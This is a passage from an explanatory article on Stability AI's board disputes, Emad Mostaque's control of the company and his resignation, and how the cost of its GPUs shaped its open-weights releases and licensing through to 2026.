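The Intel deal also led Coatue to leave the board. Coatue owned a significant stake in AMD, one of Intel's rivals, and gave up its seat on 5 October 2023 because of the conflict, according to people who spoke to Fortune and Bloomberg. Lightspeed's Gaurav Gupta, who had attended board meetings as a non-voting observer, also left that autumn. Bloomberg attributed his departure to disagreements about the company's direction.

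On 24 October Coatue wrote to the company's leaders, calling on Mostaque to resign and on the company to negotiate a sale. It said his leadership had driven out senior managers and left the company's finances precarious. It also asked what the company had paid Mostaque and his wife, Zehra Qureshi, who had been an executive there, as well as two other executives. Mostaque replied that the board had always approved such payments. Joseph Jacks, another investor, sided with Mostaque and told Mathews and Garfinkle that Coatue and Lightspeed had tried to kick him out of his own company.

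Coatue could not force Mostaque out. He said he held a majority of the votes and that no mechanism existed for removing him. The ownership figures in Hodes's complaint make this credible. Mostaque started with 70% of the shares and had 85% after buying Hodes's stake. Selling a tenth of the company to new investors would have left him with about 76%, or 63% if Hodes had kept his shares. Earlier investors and staff would have reduced those figures somewhat, but he was still well above half. Convertible notes normally carry no votes until they convert to shares, so borrowing from Intel did not weaken his control either.

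The company explored a sale. Bergen and Metz report that it approached two other AI start-ups, Cohere and Jasper, and that Cohere declined to talk. Mostaque also discussed a sale with the founders of Hugging Face, which Coatue had also backed, but they reached no deal. A spokesperson said that several parties had expressed interest but that "we are not trying to sell the company". Around the end of the year, Stability AI also received money from the server maker Supermicro.

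Mostaque resigned in March 2024 after quarrels with investors and waves of senior departures, according to *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny* (Metz and Bergen, 2024). The Decoder's summary of Forbes says he left only after his investors had united against him. Mostaque told Mathews and Garfinkle that he had been considering it for a month and that "there are better CEOs than me to scale a business". He still had a majority of the votes, so his investors could press him to leave but could not dismiss him. He also admitted to mistakes in managing the team and said the company had not focused on revenue until late 2023. A forecast from February 2024, apparently for a single month, showed revenue of $5.4 million and costs of $8 million.

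## How did the money and the GPUs shape the open-weights strategy?

Mostaque raised money partly by arguing for publishing model weights. For about a year, Stability AI used the money to train models, give GPU time to outside researchers and put many of the results online. By the end of 2023, when it was struggling to pay for its GPUs, it had begun charging businesses to use its newest models.

### Mostaque's case for openness

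His argument had three premises:

- **AI's benefits depend on open access.** When Stability AI announced its seed round in October 2022, Mostaque said the world would "only realize this potential if the technology is open and accessible to all".
- **Without an open alternative, a few closed companies will control AI.** He presented Stability AI to investors as that alternative. His pitch deck called it the "only competitor" to image models like DALL-E 2, according to Mathews and Garfinkle.
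- **An independent company can supply the alternative.** He said an "independent entity" that supported developers could "create real value and change".

Both main investors endorsed this in the same announcement. Coatue's Sri Viswanath said open-source AI could "unlock human creativity and achieve a broader good", and Lightspeed's Gaurav Gupta said an independent company like Stability AI was "best positioned to democratize generative AI". The private email a Coatue employee sent Mostaque in August is better evidence that openness attracted the firm, because there was not yet a deal to promote.

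The first premise is too strong if "access" only means being able to use a model, because OpenAI could offer that without publishing any weights. By October 2022, more than 200,000 developers had downloaded Stable Diffusion, but well over a million people had registered for Stability AI's DreamStudio website. Open weights also let people study a model, alter it and build on it without the developer's permission.

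The fear of closed control was more justified for images than for text. OpenAI and Google did not release their best image models in 2022, but Meta had already let researchers download its OPT language models, and Google had published T5.

Stability AI could publish what it liked, but only while it could pay for the chips. Mostaque controlled most of the votes, and no cloud company had a stake comparable to Microsoft's in OpenAI. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI largely relied on Microsoft's cloud, as VentureBeat (2022) noted. But Stability AI rented its main cluster from Amazon, raised most of its money in a round led by Coatue and Lightspeed, and later turned to Intel. The two venture firms complained about leadership and cash, and Mathews and Garfinkle do not report that either asked the company to stop publishing weights.

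### GPU time for outside researchers

Some research groups had the people, code and data to train a large model but not the chips. Stability AI lent them GPU time, and they published the models and credited the company, in several cases in their papers' acknowledgements.

Pythia is a set of 16 language models from EleutherAI, a research group that began as an online community of volunteers. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) thank Stability AI in *Pythia* for the computing power used to train the models. Only one of the 13 authors listed the company as an employer. The largest model has 12 billion weights. The team released all 16 under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use, along with 154 snapshots of each model saved during training and tools for reconstructing the exact order of the training data.

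Those extras allow experiments that are impossible through a paid website. For example, the team tested whether a passage's position in the training data affects how likely a model is to memorise it, and found that it does not.

Pythia used more GPU time than Stable Diffusion. The team trained two versions of each model, then retrained all of them to remove small inconsistencies in the settings. Biderman and colleagues estimated the total at 544,280 A100-hours, based on the speed of the final runs. Those runs used faster code than the first ones, so the true figure was probably higher.

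The other main case is OpenCLIP, an open version of OpenAI's CLIP, which measures how well a caption fits a picture. OpenAI had published CLIP's weights but not its training pictures. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues trained new versions on public data from LAION, which had also supplied Stable Diffusion's training pictures. They used up to 1,520 A100s at once and released every model, including the largest public CLIP models at the time.

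Stability AI supplied only part of the computing power for that paper. Cherti and colleagues trained on JUWELS Booster, a German research supercomputer with 3,744 A100s, and "partly also" on Stability AI's cluster. For one of the largest models, however, LAION's model card credits only Stability AI for the computing power. A later LAION post, *Reaching 80% zero-shot accuracy with OpenCLIP*, thanks "Emad and Stability AI" for the computing power behind an even more accurate model.

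Stability AI's support for open research helped produce both the data and a component for its best-known product, Stable Diffusion. Together with Hugging Face, the company had sponsored LAION's collection of 5.8 billion captioned pictures. Stable Diffusion also needs a text encoder, a network that turns the user's words into numbers. The first version used OpenAI's CLIP, but version 2.0, released in November 2022, used one of LAION's models instead.

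Some of this support was acknowledged in print long after Mostaque left. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) thank Stability AI for the computing behind a study of fifty training runs, although the runs may be older than the paper. The original Pythia team had decided against repeating its training with different random starting points, estimating that 25 repeats would cost about $10 million.

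### What a year of GPU time could buy

CompVis reports that Stable Diffusion used 150,000 A100-hours, which is small compared with Ezra-1's capacity. The table uses a price of $2.35 per GPU-hour, estimated from Amazon's August 2023 bill.

| Use | A100-hours | Time on 4,000 A100s | Estimated cost | Share of a year's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, first version | 150,000 | 37.5 hours | $350,000 | 0.4% |
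| Pythia, all runs | 544,280 | 5.7 days | $1.3 million | 1.6% |
| Whole cluster for a year | 35 million | 365 days | $82 million | 100% |

Most of the bill must therefore have gone to other models, failed experiments, serving customers and idle time. In November 2022, for example, Mostaque said the company was training GPT-NeoX, an EleutherAI language model, on 1,000 A100s. Running that many GPUs for a month uses 730,000 GPU-hours, almost five times what it took to train Stable Diffusion.

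It is unclear how much of the cluster outside groups used in total. But Pythia's estimated cost is about 1.3% of the $99 million Stability AI expected to spend on computing in 2023, so it would have taken dozens of grants that size to cause the cash shortage.

### How free models were supposed to make money

Mostaque told Weights & Biases that open source was "a great business model" and a way to close the digital divide. Stability AI would help build open models and then "scale and customize them for customers". It also sold pictures through DreamStudio and access to an API, which let other companies' software send requests to a model on its servers.

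Generating pictures was cheap. Mostaque said in November 2022 that each one had taken about 5.6 seconds at launch and now took 0.9 seconds. If a single A100 did the work, the cost fell from about 0.4 cents a picture to 0.06 cents. But competitors could download the same weights, rent the same chips and sell the results under the 2022 licence, so Stability AI would have found it hard to charge much more than its competitors did.

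Custom models might have been harder to copy, because each would depend on a customer's own data. Mostaque had also promised models for national governments, but the company failed to develop them, according to Data Center Dynamics' summary of Forbes.

By October 2023 the company was relying mainly on its plan to resell computing power, with a forecast of $139 million for 2024. It also considered renting a cluster of A100s from CoreWeave and passing it on to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A former employee told Forbes that "the line internally was that we are not reselling compute" and called the work "some of the dirtiest feeling stuff".

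The forecast looks unrealistic if the revenue had to come from Ezra-1 alone. To earn $139 million from 4,000 A100s, Stability AI would have had to rent out all of them every hour of the year at $3.97 an hour. Amazon charged about $2.40 to customers who reserved the same chips for a year. Stability AI would also have had no A100s left for its own research. It could have rented more chips to resell, but it was not then paying for all the chips it already had.

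### The retreat from free commercial use

Stability AI kept publishing weights as its finances worsened, but it limited who could make money from them.

| Date | Release or licence | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion, under CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | Free, except for a list of banned uses |
| July 2023 | SDXL 1.0, a larger image model, under a similar licence | Free, except for a list of banned uses |
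| November 2023 | Stable Video Diffusion and SDXL Turbo | Not allowed |
| December 2023 | Paid membership for newer models | $20 a month for small businesses; negotiated fees for larger ones |
| July 2024 | Community License | Free for businesses with annual revenue under $1 million; paid licence above that |

Smith described the December 2023 membership as a pivot away from the company's open-source business model. Stability AI told Smith that the revenue would help it build better models for businesses and researchers. The models still had open weights, and personal and research use remained free.

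Membership fees from small customers could not have solved the cash problem. Covering Stability AI's $8 million in monthly spending at $20 per member would have taken 400,000 subscribers, twice the number of developers who had downloaded Stable Diffusion by October 2022. Larger businesses would pay more, but the company could not withdraw its older models, so a business that did not want to pay could keep using SDXL 1.0 for free.

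The July 2024 licence partly reversed the retreat by letting small businesses use the models for free again. Stability AI's website now offers a "Self-Hosted License" alongside its paid API.

### Why the strategy failed

One explanation is that a company cannot recover the cost of training models it gives away. The newsletter article *Stability's Open-Source Trap*, from Roko's Basilisk, argues that users of Stability AI's models captured much of the commercial value. Meta also gave away its Llama models, but its large advertising business meant that the models did not need to earn money directly.

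The figures only partly support this. Stability AI expected $11 million in revenue in 2023, about 30 times the estimated cost of the GPU time for Stable Diffusion's recorded training, so even a free model could apparently bring in more than its final training run cost. But that revenue would cover only a ninth of the company's computing costs, and the company also had to pay wages.

That makes overspending a stronger explanation. Stability AI hired quickly and took on a huge cluster before it had a business that could support it. Smith, citing the data firm Dealroom, reported in February 2024 that Stability had more than 190 employees and had raised $101 million before the Intel deal. Mistral, a French AI start-up that also published weights, had 51 employees and had raised $537 million.

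Former employees also blamed management. One told Mathews and Garfinkle that there was "literally no structure in place", and another said there was no clear business strategy. Mostaque replied that it would have been "weird" for a company doing such early research to have a defined strategy. He blamed a "clash of cultures" and some leaders he had hired and later fired. But cutting staff would not have been enough to break even, because computing alone cost nine times the forecast revenue.

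Competition made it harder for Stability AI to earn more. Mathews and Garfinkle report that Midjourney was improving its image generator quickly, that Adobe had released one, and that OpenAI launched DALL-E 3 in September 2023. Those companies could charge for their best models without giving away the weights. Better rivals may explain why sales did not catch up with costs, but Stability AI was already late paying Amazon in 2022, when Stable Diffusion was new and hugely popular.

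Spending was therefore probably the main cause of Stability AI's financial trouble. Giving the weights away made it worse by limiting what the company could charge, and competition left the company little time to find another source of income.

The releases had value despite the commercial failure. A former employee told Forbes, in a passage quoted by OSnews, that even if Stability AI had made no money from its models, "the broader ecosystem benefitted in a huge, huge way". Pythia and OpenCLIP support that view, because other researchers could use both without paying to train them again.

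### Stability AI and Mostaque after March 2024

In June 2024 Stability AI appointed Prem Akkaraju, a former head of the visual effects company Weta Digital, as chief executive. It also announced new funding, reportedly worth $80 million (SiliconANGLE, *Stability AI appoints new CEO and closes funding round reportedly worth $80M*, 2024). National Technology News' *UK generative AI firm Stability AI ‘raises $80m’ in funding* listed Coatue and Lightspeed among the investors. By December the company had cleared all its debt and Coatue was back on the board, according to Fortune (2024).

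On 25 August 2026 Stability AI (2026) announced another $76 million in funding, from investors including Universal Music Group, Warner Music Group, Sony Music Group and the games publisher Electronic Arts. The company said it had raised a total of $232 million under Akkaraju, including convertible notes, which is more than twice the 2022 seed round. It did not disclose a valuation. AMD Ventures also invested, so the company again has money from a chipmaker, though it has not announced any commitment to buy AMD's chips.

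Dina (2026) points out in *Universal, Warner and Sony just bought into an AI model* that the company now has a narrower purpose. It makes tools for professionals in music, games and entertainment. It has also closed its London office and shifted its focus to the United States, according to Tech.eu's *Stability AI raises $76M, with Warner and Sony investing* (2026).

Stability AI still publishes some weights. Shortly before the August round, it released Stable Audio 3.0, a family of open-weight music models that it says it trained entirely on licensed data. Ed Newton-Rex, then its head of audio, left in 2023 after objecting to the company's approach to copyright, according to Mathews and Garfinkle. Dina reports that copyright cases against the company continue.

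Mostaque still saw closed control of AI as the danger when he left. His stated reason for leaving appears in the headline of NYU Tandon's *Stability AI CEO steps down ‘to fix concentration of power in AI’*. He told Mathews and Garfinkle that his next project would be in "decentralized AI", with models for individual countries, sciences and industries and shared infrastructure to connect them, but he did not tell them who would pay for it. Today most of the money for leading open-weight models comes from large technology companies and the investors behind well-funded start-ups, many of them Chinese.
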